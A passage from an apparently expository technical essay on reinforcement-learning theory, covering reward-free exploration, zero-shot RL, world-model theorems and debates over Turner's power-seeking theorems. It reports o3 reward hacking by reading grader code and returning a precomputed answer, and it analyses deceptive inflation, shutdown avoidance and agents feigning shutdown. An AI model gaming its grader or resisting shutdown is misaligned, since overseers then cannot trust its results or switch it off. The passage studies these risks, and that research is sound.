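They prove that if training on such estimates produces a policy worse than the truly best one, that policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The raters' estimate of the chosen policy is at least as high as their estimate of the best one, but its true score is lower, so they must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best policy. A designer who knows what the raters can see and how they form beliefs can sometimes correct for this. In other cases, no amount of feedback determines the true reward.

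Automatic graders of language models raise a related problem, because the model may or may not be able to see how the grader works. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could read the scoring function, and in under 1% of runs on a broader set, where it usually couldn't. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to hiding the scoring function. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. A model that runs code on the same computer as the grader can therefore still have access to it, even if the modeller leaves the grader out of the state.

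## Learning before the reward is known, and what it costs

An agent that sees the state but no reward can still learn how its environment behaves, and a designer can supply the reward later. This makes the rewardless MDP useful in practice as well as in proofs. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) named this method in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* and proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how much data it needs. They point out that designers often adjust a reward by trial and error, and that an ordinary learner would need new data after every change.

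In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes of H steps each and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and must find, from its records alone, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. With high probability, the same records must be enough for every reward function, including one that an adversary picks after seeing them. The method's data requirement is the number of episodes, K.

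The parcel robot could learn in this way if the firm gave it an intact parcel at the start of each episode and let it see the parcel's condition. It would find that driving fast breaks an intact parcel about half the time, and could then serve an owner who pays for intact parcels or one who pays for time at the bay. If it recorded only its position, its data would not show whether parcels broke, however many episodes it ran. So "every reward function" means every reward function on the states that the agent records.

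### How the agent explores without a reward

Random movement is a poor way to explore. If an agent reaches a far corner only by choosing correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, random choices will get it there about once in a million episodes. The algorithm by Jin and colleagues therefore looks for each state deliberately:

1. For each state s and each step h, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. An ordinary learning algorithm called EULER then finds policies that reach s at that step as often as possible. On arrival, these policies choose an action at random, so that the agent tries all of them.
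2. Put all the policies in a pool. In each new episode, draw one at random, follow it and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. If the agent took an action in some state 200 times and arrived in s′ 50 times, the estimate for s′ is 0.25.
4. When a reward function arrives, find a good policy for the estimated MDP by any standard planning method.

With 100 states and 10 steps, the agent has 1,000 temporary rewards to learn from before it collects its main data.

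Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect enough data about them. The algorithm can ignore a state at step h if every policy has a probability below δ = ε/(2SH²) of being there, where S is the number of states. There are at most S × H such cases, and each can affect a total reward of at most H, so together they change a policy's value by at most S × H × δ × H = ε/2. For every other state, the pool tries each action with at least 1/(2SAH) of the highest probability any policy could achieve, where A is the number of actions.

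Another way to explore is to look for the policy that spreads its visits most evenly, as measured by entropy, but Jin and colleagues calculate that a published algorithm of this kind would need a number of episodes that grows with S⁵. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) replace the separate searches with a single learning run. They give the agent a temporary reward of 1/(c + N) for taking an action in a state, which favours the actions it has tried least. Here c is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has already taken that action in that state at that step of the episode. When the real reward arrives, their planner subtracts a penalty where there is little data.

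### Why an unknown reward costs more

Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes when ε is small, and that every reward-free algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² in the worst case. These rates omit constants and logarithms, as do the others below. Ridel and Cohen settled the remaining question about H for MDPs whose transition probabilities may change from one step of an episode to the next. They proved that

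H³S²A/ε² episodes

are necessary in the worst case, and an earlier algorithm by Ménard and colleagues already achieved this rate. When the learner knows the reward from the start, the corresponding rate is

H³SA/ε².

Leaving the reward open multiplies the number of episodes needed by S, because S²A replaces SA in the formula. With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10¹⁰ episodes when the reward is left open and 10⁸ when it is known. The formulas omit constants and describe the hardest MDPs of a given size, so these numbers don't predict how many episodes a real task would need.

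The extra factor comes from the number of states an action can lead to. Suppose an action leads to any of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If the reward is fixed beforehand, for example at 1 in half of the states and 0 in the others, the agent only needs to estimate the action's average reward, and its estimate will typically be wrong by about 0.004.

An agent that must be ready for any reward needs the probabilities of all 100 destinations. It has reached each of them about 100 times, so some of its estimates are slightly too high and others slightly too low. An adversary who sees the true probabilities and the estimates can give a reward of 1 to exactly the destinations whose estimates are too high. The errors then add up to about 0.04 instead of cancelling. Because the total error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, reducing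 it to 0.004 takes about 100 times as many trials.

To prove the lower bound, Jin and colleagues place many states of this kind at the end of a branching path. When reaching one of them earns a reward of 1, any good policy must go there and then choose well. Any of these states could be the rewarded one, so the learner must know the destination probabilities for every action in all of them. With about S states and about S destinations per action, this gives a factor of S²A. Ridel and Cohen also let the learner wait at the start, and use rewards that require it to leave at one particular step. The learner then has to learn the transitions separately for each step, which adds the remaining factor of H.

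This explanation also suggests that the penalty will be small when each action has few possible results. Each of the parcel robot's actions has at most two, so estimating all the probabilities is hardly more work than estimating one average. The factor of S is a serious problem for tasks in which an action can lead to almost any state.

### When only some rewards are possible

The adversary in the example did damage by choosing the reward after seeing the estimates. If somebody fixes N reward functions before exploration starts, an unlucky match between a reward and the errors is much less likely. This is task-agnostic exploration. According to *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), any algorithm for it needs at least about

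log(N) H²SA/ε² episodes.

The paper attributes the factor log N to the need to estimate N reward functions accurately at the same time. For 1,000 tasks, log N is about 6.9, far below the factor of 100 for arbitrary rewards on 100 states. The two factors are related. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to give each of 100 states a reward of 0 or 1, and the logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69, so allowing all these rewards again gives a factor proportional to the number of states.

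*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if the number of candidate rewards is at most polynomial in the number of states S, actions A and steps H, the sample complexity matches the known-reward rate for sufficiently small ε. The required ε can be very small because the paper's bound has a second term, which Ridel and Cohen list as H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, this term is larger than the main one unless ε is below 10⁻¹².

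Ridel and Cohen greatly reduce the second term, to H⁴S²A/ε. The main term is then larger when ε is below 0.001, on a scale where the total reward can reach 10. But at ε = 0.1 their second term is still 10¹⁰ episodes, the same as the rate for arbitrary rewards. They acknowledge a gap between the upper and lower bounds at low accuracy, so a better algorithm may exist. For now, having a short list of rewards is proven to reduce the number of episodes mainly for learners that need very accurate policies.

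Assuming that similar states behave alike can also reduce the number of episodes needed. In a linear MDP, d known features describe each state and action, such as a robot's speed and the weight of its load. Every transition probability and reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, give an algorithm that needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes to prepare for every such reward. They also prove that a learner given its reward in advance can need about d²H²/ε². Both bounds grow with d², but they differ by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 for ten-step episodes.

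*Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) covers a related model, in which the unknown transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known functions. The sample complexity is again proportional to d², with a lower bound of d²/ε² and an upper bound of d²H²/ε² when the total reward can be as large as H.

The table compares the main factors for an MDP with 100 states and 10 actions, leaving out H and ε.

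| Rewards the learner must be ready for | Main factor | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, known from the start | SA | 1,000 |
| 1,000 rewards, fixed before exploration | SA log N | 6,900 |
| Any reward function on the states | S²A | 100,000 |
| Any reward that is linear in 20 known features | d² | 400 |

The low figure in the last row depends on somebody having found 20 features that correctly describe the transitions and every later reward. Choosing a few features rules out most reward functions before exploration begins, by the same dimension count as for abstract states.

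Assuming linearity also doesn't remove the factor of S for tabular MDPs. Any tabular MDP can be written as a linear MDP with a separate feature for each state-action pair. With 100 states and 10 actions, d is 1,000 and d² is a million, which is worse than the 100,000 in the table. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that the hardest linear MDPs are difficult even when the reward is known, so a learner gains little from knowing it.

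### Preparing policies in advance

After exploration, the agent still has to find a policy for each new reward. In a small MDP it can store the estimated transitions, which take 100,000 numbers for 100 states and 10 actions, and plan again for each reward. This is impractical when the states are camera images. Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to do most of the computation before the reward is known, so that the agent can produce a policy for a new reward without further training.

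One useful quantity to store is the successor measure, Mπ(s, a, s′). It is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Turner and colleagues' vector f contains the same kind of count for a single starting state. The value of the action under any reward function R on the states is then

Qπ(s, a) = Σ Mπ(s, a, s′) R(s′), summed over all s′.

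A new reward changes only R, so the agent can re-evaluate the policy with one multiplication per state. But the agent needs a separate table for each policy, and with 100 states and 10 actions in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies.

Successor features replace the visits to individual states by totals of d chosen features. Let φ(s) be the list of features of state s, and let ψπ(s, a) be their expected discounted totals under policy π. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), then

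Qπ(s, a) = w · ψπ(s, a).

Suppose the parcel robot's features are "intact" and "at the bay", each worth 1 when true and 0 otherwise. From the dock, with γ at 0.9 as before, always driving slowly gives discounted totals of 10 for "intact" and 4.74 for "at the bay", while always driving fast gives 1.82 and 4.74. If an owner sets the reward at 1 for each intact step and 0.5 for each step at the bay, the exact values are 10 + 2.37 = 12.37 for slow driving and 1.82 + 2.37 = 4.19 for fast driving.

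Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 only when an intact parcel is at the bay. No weighted sum of the two features gives this reward. The closest fit, counting the four states equally, gives each feature a weight of one third. The estimated values are then 4.91 for slow driving and 2.19 for fast driving, compared with true values of 4.74 and 0.56. In this case the better policy still has the higher estimate, but the estimate for fast driving is almost four times the true value. A third feature, "intact and at the bay", would make the calculation exact.

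The features described so far evaluate a given policy. To prepare policies for many rewards, researchers train a network that also takes the weights z as input. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the network predicts ψ(s, a, z), the feature totals under a policy π_z that always takes the action with the largest ψ(s, a, z) · z. Each z therefore has its own policy, trained to be optimal for the reward z · φ.

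### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require somebody to choose or learn φ first. A forward-backward representation learns two functions together instead, such that

Mπ(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′), where π is the policy π_z.

The forward function F describes where the policy will go from s after action a, and the backward function B describes the destination s′. Each returns d numbers. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists one advantage of this approach as needing no separate training goal for basic features. When a reward is given, the agent computes z as the sum of B(s′)R(s′) over all states and takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. If the factorisation is exact and each policy π_z is optimal for its own z, choosing actions this way is optimal for the new reward. Because each z is linked to a policy, the agent avoids a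 computationally intensive search for the right one.

Training needs only recorded transitions. If M counts visits from the next step onwards, the number of visits to s′ should equal the probability that the next state is s′, plus γ times the expected number of visits to s′ from that next state. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* gives the corresponding training loss, which contains no reward.

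An exact factorisation that works for every reward generally saves no space. Suppose M also counts the current state, and let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under one policy. The table of visits from each state is then (I − γP)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This matrix is invertible, so it can't be a product of F and B unless d is at least the number of states.

With smaller d, the agent can't distinguish all rewards. For 100 states and d = 50, the function B turns 100 rewards, one per state, into 50 numbers, so at least 50 of the 100 dimensions have no effect on z. If two owners' rewards differ only in those dimensions, the agent behaves identically for both.

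Better training can reduce other errors but can't remove this limit. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that biased value estimates can make a learned policy merely imitate the recorded behaviour. It reports that attention-based networks for F and B perform better on new rewards than the original designs. They could help an agent that estimates values badly, but they don't help with a reward that B discards.

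The method also doesn't cover some objectives because they are not expected totals of reward. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a case in which the optimal policy chooses uniformly at random, and valid forward and backward functions exist but may not produce it. The robot whose owner wanted to help the worse-off client would have a similar difficulty, because its best policy was to flip a coin.

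### Do capable agents have to know the transitions?

A forward-backward agent can act for many rewards without storing a transition table. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent serving many goals must learn the transition probabilities, in the sense that one can recover them from its choices.

Their theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the state and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. A goal is a sequence of up to n conditions, such as "eventually reach the bay" or "be at the dock on the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. One can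 then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. In the parcel robot example, this requires the machine that mends broken parcels, because the theorem doesn't apply if a broken parcel stays broken. The robot chooses between two goals with its first move. If that move is slow, the robot succeeds if at most k of its next 20 fast trips with an intact parcel cause a breakage. If it is fast, the robot succeeds if more than k of them do.

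The first move of a robot that maximises its chance of success shows which outcome is likelier. When the true probability of breakage is 0.5, the chance of at most 9 breakages is 0.41 and the chance of at most 10 is 0.59. The robot therefore starts fast when k is 9 and slowly when k is 10, so an observer can infer that about half of such trips cause a breakage. If the probability were 0.1, the robot would switch from a fast start to a slow one between k = 1 and k = 2.

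For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51, but lowering this bound to 0.01 requires n = 5,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error at n = 51 is at most 0.14. The bound is weak for rare events, so a capable agent may know little about rare accidents. For example, if fast driving breaks one parcel in 1,000, the error at n = 51 can be about 0.006, six times the probability itself.

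The proof doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

They also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, giving some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. Still, the average error in the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny compared with those in which researchers most want to recover a model.

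Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a world model, meaning an approximation of the transition function. They acknowledge that the agent may not use this information to plan, even though its policy contains it. The theorem also depends on the agent answering many questions that are closely tied to individual transition probabilities, so an agent with a wide range of useful skills may not have learned every transition.

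*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. For deterministic agents, it also shows that choices between only two sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks like log(n)/n instead of 1/√n.

Cifuentes's extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent can move at random until the relevant events have happened, so its only decision is which bet to take at the start. To choose the right one, it must know the probability, even though it will never see whether it won. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long.

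If the goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent does not need to know the hidden environment. The parcel robot, for example, can perform perfectly on every goal about its camera images without knowing how often parcels break. Competence at many goals reveals only the parts of the environment those goals depend on.

### What one reward reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem unnatural, and ask what one can learn from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. They keep the reward fixed and draw the environment at random, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. The reward can be any function of the state that isn't constant. They prove that learning the optimal policy gives exactly

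n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 100 states and 10 actions, this is about 332 bits.

The proof relies on symmetry. There are mⁿ deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Swapping the labels of actions can turn an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so all policies are equally likely to be optimal. Ties have probability zero. Learning which of the mⁿ policies is optimal therefore gives log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits. The result holds for discounted totals, for long-run averages and, apart from some one-step cases, for totals over a fixed number of steps.

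This is much less than a full description of the environment. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 99,000 transition probabilities, because the last probability for each action in each state follows from the others. Writing each one to ten binary digits takes 990,000 bits, about 3,000 times as many as the policy provides. An agent with one goal can therefore be optimal while its policy leaves most details of its environment undetermined.

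The exact number of bits depends on the distribution from which the random environments are drawn, and real environments have regularities that this distribution almost never produces. In the original parcel example, slow and fast driving are equally good once the parcel is broken, so the optimal policy isn't unique. For an owner who pays for intact parcels, "always drive slowly" is optimal whether fast driving breaks half of them or one in ten. Someone who learns that this policy is optimal can tell that slow driving is at least as safe as fast driving, but not how dangerous fast driving is.

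Harwood and colleagues leave policies with memory, random policies and imperfect performance to later work. Their reward depends only on the state, so the result doesn't cover cases where the owner rewards particular actions.

### When to leave the reward open

Turner and colleagues leave the reward open to predict behaviour. A modeller who wants an agent to learn can decide by asking who will choose the reward, and when:

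- Before collecting any data, write down several rewards that future owners might plausibly want, and check that the recorded states can express them. If the parcel's condition is missing, add it first. Better exploration or planning can't replace it later.
- If there is only one reward and somebody already knows it, use it from the start. The agent can then ignore transitions that don't affect its choice.
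- If there are several possible rewards and somebody can fix the list before exploration, explore for that list. Keep in mind that the proven saving may require very high accuracy.
- If new rewards will depend on how earlier policies behaved, and the agent can always return to the environment, compare the cost of learning afresh with the cost of exploring for everything. Learning afresh costs about SA each time and reward-free exploration about S²A once, so in the worst case the latter pays off after roughly S rewards. With 100 states, a firm that expects to change its reward five times should probably learn afresh.
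- If the agent can't return to the environment after the reward arrives, and nobody can say what the reward will be, leave it open and budget for the extra data.
- If the plan is to compress everything into d features, test it on rewards that played no part in choosing them. For the parcel robot, "an intact parcel at the bay" is a better test than either condition alone.

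## Judging claims about most reward functions

Turner and colleagues' main result is that, in many environments, most reward functions favour keeping options open. How far this applies to a real agent depends on how we count reward functions and on which states carry the rewards.

### Optimality probability and POWER

Suppose we draw a reward function at random from some distribution. The optimality probability of an action in a state is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes that action in that state. For example, an agent faces two doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. If the rooms' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each door has an optimality probability of 1/2. If the left room has the higher reward in every draw, the left door has an optimality probability of 1 and the right door has 0.

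POWER describes a state instead of an action. It starts from the average, over reward functions, of the best value the agent can get from that state. Turner and colleagues subtract the reward of the current state, over which the agent has no control, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the best discounted value from s, and E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay for ever, or move to one other state and stay there, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can stay in the first state but can occupy the second only on alternate steps, POWER is about 0.58 when γ is near 1.

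The parcel robot's POWER depends on how the modeller groups its states. With all four environment states, uniform rewards and γ near 1, POWER is about 0.62 when the parcel is intact and 0.5 when it is broken. This is because a robot with an intact parcel can choose between two long-run average rewards, one over the intact states and one over the broken states, but once the parcel is broken, only the broken average is available. If the states are grouped into just "dock" and "bay", POWER is 0.5 in both.

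An action that leads to higher POWER can still be suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give a small graph in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. The same numbers can arise in a road layout where one road leads to a lay-by and the other goes straight to a junction with two car parks. At the lay-by, a car can park for good or drive on to the junction. The lay-by has more POWER because all three parking places can still be reached from it, but going there is optimal only if it is the best of the three places to park.

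POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues note that some sequence of choices would let you buy a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a version for limited agents, which uses the policy an agent would find for each reward function. Under this version, a state with three exits can have less POWER than a state with two if the agent will never discover two of the three.

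### What "most" counts

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and list every function made by reassigning its rewards among the states. They call this list its orbit. For example, a function that gives 1 to one of four states and 0 to the rest has an orbit of four functions. They say that most reward functions favour one action, right, over another, left, if at least as many functions in every orbit strictly favour right as strictly favour left. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions.

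Suppose that everything the agent can do after going left has a counterpart after going right, and going right also offers something extra. The proof swaps the rewards of the matching states, which turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Different functions stay different after the swap, so the functions favouring left can't outnumber those favouring right.

The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. For such an agent, only the long-run pattern of visits matters, such as staying in one state for ever or alternating between two. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns available from the current state. The theorem has two conditions:

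- some exchange of pairs of states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D;
- the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any pattern outside these sets that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

Then, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour D as favour D′. If D also contains a pattern that is not a copy of anything in D′ and could be uniquely best, the reverse claim is false.

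This theorem predicts where the agent ends up but not which action it takes first. Predicting a choice between two actions also requires that the patterns reachable after one be separate from those reachable after the other. This condition doesn't hold for the road to the lay-by, because both roads lead to the car parks, but it does hold for shutdown, because a terminal state leads nowhere else. If an agent could instead settle permanently in either of two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

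Another result from Turner and colleagues holds at every discount factor, but it requires the whole discounted pattern of visits to match, including the states visited along the way. They use it to suggest that an optimal robot in a room with a vase tends not to break the vase immediately. Ofer objected that swapping "intact" and "broken" turns every reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase.

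An example with a short corridor shows that these claims are about different events. A robot moves from the start to the middle and then to the end, where it stays, and it can break the vase on either move. With independent rewards and γ near 1, never breaking the vase is optimal with probability 1/2. In half of the remaining cases, the middle has a higher reward with the vase intact, so the robot should wait and break it on the second move. Sparing the vase on the first move is therefore optimal with probability 3/4, although the vase survives only half the time.

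### Splitting one state into many

We can work out Ofer's earlier objection, that one end state might really be a million, exactly on a small graph. An agent can go down to one absorbing state, which it can never leave, or right, where it can choose among three. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed and γ is near 1, each of the four absorbing states is equally likely to be best, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

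If we replace the lower state with k copies and let the agent choose among them, going down is optimal with probability k/(k + 3). If chance picks the copy instead, going down is worth the average reward of the k copies. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, this average exceeds all three rewards on the right with probability (1 + 1/k)/8. As k grows, this probability approaches 1/8, because the average approaches 1/2 and three draws all fall below 1/2 with probability 1/8. If all the copies must share one reward, splitting the state doesn't change the probability that going down is optimal.

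| Probability that going down is optimal | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the copy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Chance chooses the copy | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.125 | 1/8 |
| All copies share one reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/4 |

So the same split can make going down nearly certain to be optimal, halve its chance of being optimal, or leave that chance unchanged. Turner replied to ofer that the agent's encodings and the dynamics fix the states. That determines how many copies there are and who chooses among them, but not whether they share a reward, which depends on what people want from the agent. If the copies always share a reward, merging them is model-irrelevant and gives back the original graph.

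Splitting every end state into the same number of versions doesn't change the answer when the agent chooses among them. If a new camera distinguishes ten versions of each of the four end states, going right reaches 30 of the 40, which is still three quarters. The answer changes when one side is divided more finely than the other.

When chance chooses among the k lower copies, the two meanings of "most" can disagree. Let k be 10, and take a reward function that gives 1 to a single end state and 0 to the rest. If the 1 is on a lower copy, going down averages 0.1 and going right gives 0, so going down is better in 10 of the 13 possible assignments. Now take a function that gives 0 to one end state and 1 to the rest. Going right is better in 10 of the 13 assignments and equally good in the other three. Neither action is better in most assignments of every orbit, even though going right is better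 with probability about 0.86 when rewards are uniform.

The theorem's first condition fails here, so this doesn't contradict it. Going down now leads to a random mixture of ten end states, and no exchange of states turns that mixture into a single certain end state. Ofer made the same point about a version of Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost, where no policy can guarantee a particular final screen. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy and leave approximate symmetries to later work.

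### The action log

Ofer's other argument adds a log of all the agent's past actions to the state, instead of adding extra end states. The environment is deterministic and always gives the agent the same number of actions. The log affects nothing else, but it ensures that different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The graph therefore becomes a tree with equal branching everywhere, like the tree of texts in language-model training.

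If every state in this tree has an independent reward from the same distribution, the possible future rewards have the same distribution from every state. POWER is then equal everywhere, and no action is more likely to be optimal than another. This includes shutting down, because the log keeps recording the agent's choices after shutdown, even though they no longer have any effect. Ofer thought it made no sense that a harmless record could remove the usual reasons for avoiding shutdown.

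Turner accepted the calculation but replied that rewards carried over from the old states don't depend on the log, so they still favour avoiding shutdown exactly as often as before. These are a tiny fraction of the reward functions possible on the new states. For example, with four original states and two actions, a reward function on the original states has four free numbers. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible logs, so a reward function on the logged states has 1,024 free numbers for that step alone.

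Rewards that depend on the log can also make any behaviour optimal. For instance, constant twitching is optimal for a robot that gets a reward whenever the log shows a twitch. Turner therefore didn't expect most reward functions on the logged states to favour any particular kind of action. He still expected people's actual goals to favour some actions, because those goals are not random preferences over logs.

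Ofer asked what made the log special, since a security camera in the robot's room, whose recordings are part of the state, could serve the same purpose. Turner answered that the camera stops recording the robot's choices once the robot has been blown up, whereas the log continues. With the camera, a destroyed robot has only one future whatever it "chooses", so the branching is no longer equal. Ofer replied that one could instead imagine the robot's motors sealed in a box. The robot could then affect nothing outside the box, much as if it were dead, but its movements would still leave traces.

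Ofer also pointed out that in some environments the state records past actions without anyone adding a log. If the dynamics are deterministic and reversible, the present state determines every earlier state, and therefore every earlier action, except where two actions would have had the same effect. A state that lists the position of every atom might be like this. Independent rewards on such detailed states would favour no action.

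Ofer proposed a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to reward functions with short descriptions. A function that assigns an arbitrary reward to each sequence of 20 two-way choices takes about a million bits to write down, so it would get very little weight. Turner replied that the definition of POWER can use this prior, but that its effect wasn't obvious to him. Some reward functions over action sequences also have short descriptions, such as "reward 1 if the log begins with these actions", and these would keep more weight.

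Elsewhere Turner proved that, where his theorems apply, a simplicity prior can't make power-seeking reward functions arbitrarily rare. Adding a short piece of code that swaps states can turn a program for a reward function that doesn't favour seeking power into a program for one that does. If that code takes 15 bits, the power-seeking functions together have at least 1/32,768 of the probability of the others. Turner calls this bound very loose. It rules out a probability of zero, but it is far too low to show that most of the probability is on power-seeking functions.

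Turner and ofer agree on the mathematics. Independent rewards on the logged states give equal POWER, and rewards carried over from the old states give the old predictions, so the log doesn't refute the theorems. They still disagree about which reward distribution represents the goals agents will have. Ofer seems right that the environment alone can't decide this, since the same room can be modelled with either set of states. Turner's claim that real goals mostly don't depend on such records is plausible, but it concerns people and training, and neither of them offered evidence for it.

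The exchange also raises a problem for Turner's rule that the states are whatever the policy receives. If an agent's input includes its whole action log, then under this rule the log is part of the state. A theorist who considers all reward functions on those states can't predict anything. To make a prediction, the theorist has to restrict the rewards, which means assuming something about the agent's goals.

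### From optimal policies to training

Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They considered any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever a parameter leads to A, some rearrangement of it leads to B.

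The definition of retargetability applies even to procedures that pursue no reward. Suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from A to B. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, because no rearrangement changes its choice.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the size of the majority. If n rearrangements each turn a choice of A into a choice of B, and they never produce the same parameter twice, then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that lead to B as lead to A. In the small graph, the reward of the lower state can be swapped with that of any of the three states on the right, so the ratio is at least three to one, which agrees with the probability of 3/4.

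Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items. Suppose the reward depends only on the items the player holds at the end, each with its own positive value. There is a key in the first room and a sword further on. An agent that can explore three more rooms stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values makes it leave.

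That swap is more realistic than exchanging the rewards of arbitrary screens, because designers do choose values for items. Its effect also depends on the agent's ability to explore. The well-known algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable and so produce stronger tendencies of this kind. They describe their analysis as semi-formal, and the step from a video game to agents that seek power over people remains speculative.

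They also note in a footnote that a reward function need not describe the goals of the agent it trains. Turner has since become much more critical of the original work. In 2023 he wrote that his account of the theorems was technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his view, real policies are not optimal, and reward functions are signals that adjust a network during training, not goals. He considers the work on retargetability more applicable to realistic agents.

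Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the argument to learned goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports their conclusion that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument considers the goals that fit the training data, a set more clearly linked to a trained system than the set of all permutations of a reward. But *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether current systems represent shutdown as a cost.

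### When accepting shutdown is stable

An alternative to counting reward functions is to start with an agent that accepts shutdown and ask whether it would still accept it in a slightly different environment. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) proves that it would in two cases.

In the first case, the policy is near-optimal for a known reward function. The paper measures changes to the MDP with a bisimulation metric. If a change is small enough and of a suitable kind, going to the safe shutdown state as soon as possible is still optimal, and the average time to get there increases only slightly.

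In the second case, the policy is a fixed, well-behaved function on a structured set of states. Such a policy can model an agent built on a language model. It doesn't have to be near-optimal, which matters because, according to the paper, near-optimal agents for real-world goals are extremely unlikely ever to exist.

Stability can fail when the change adds a state in which the agent only plays dead. Such a state can be very close to real shutdown in the metric, but the agent can leave it. If leaving brings a reward of 0.001 and nothing else, the difference in value is tiny, but an optimal agent still leaves. An engineer relying on the result must therefore check that the system is really off, because a small distance doesn't guarantee it.

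These results are compatible with Turner and colleagues' theorem, because a particular reward function can favour shutdown in a whole family of similar environments even if most of its permutations don't. An engineer who knows the reward will usually learn more from the stability result, but a forecaster can't use that result's first case without knowing the reward.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the use of these theorems in arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. He argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges, and he concentrates on three in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

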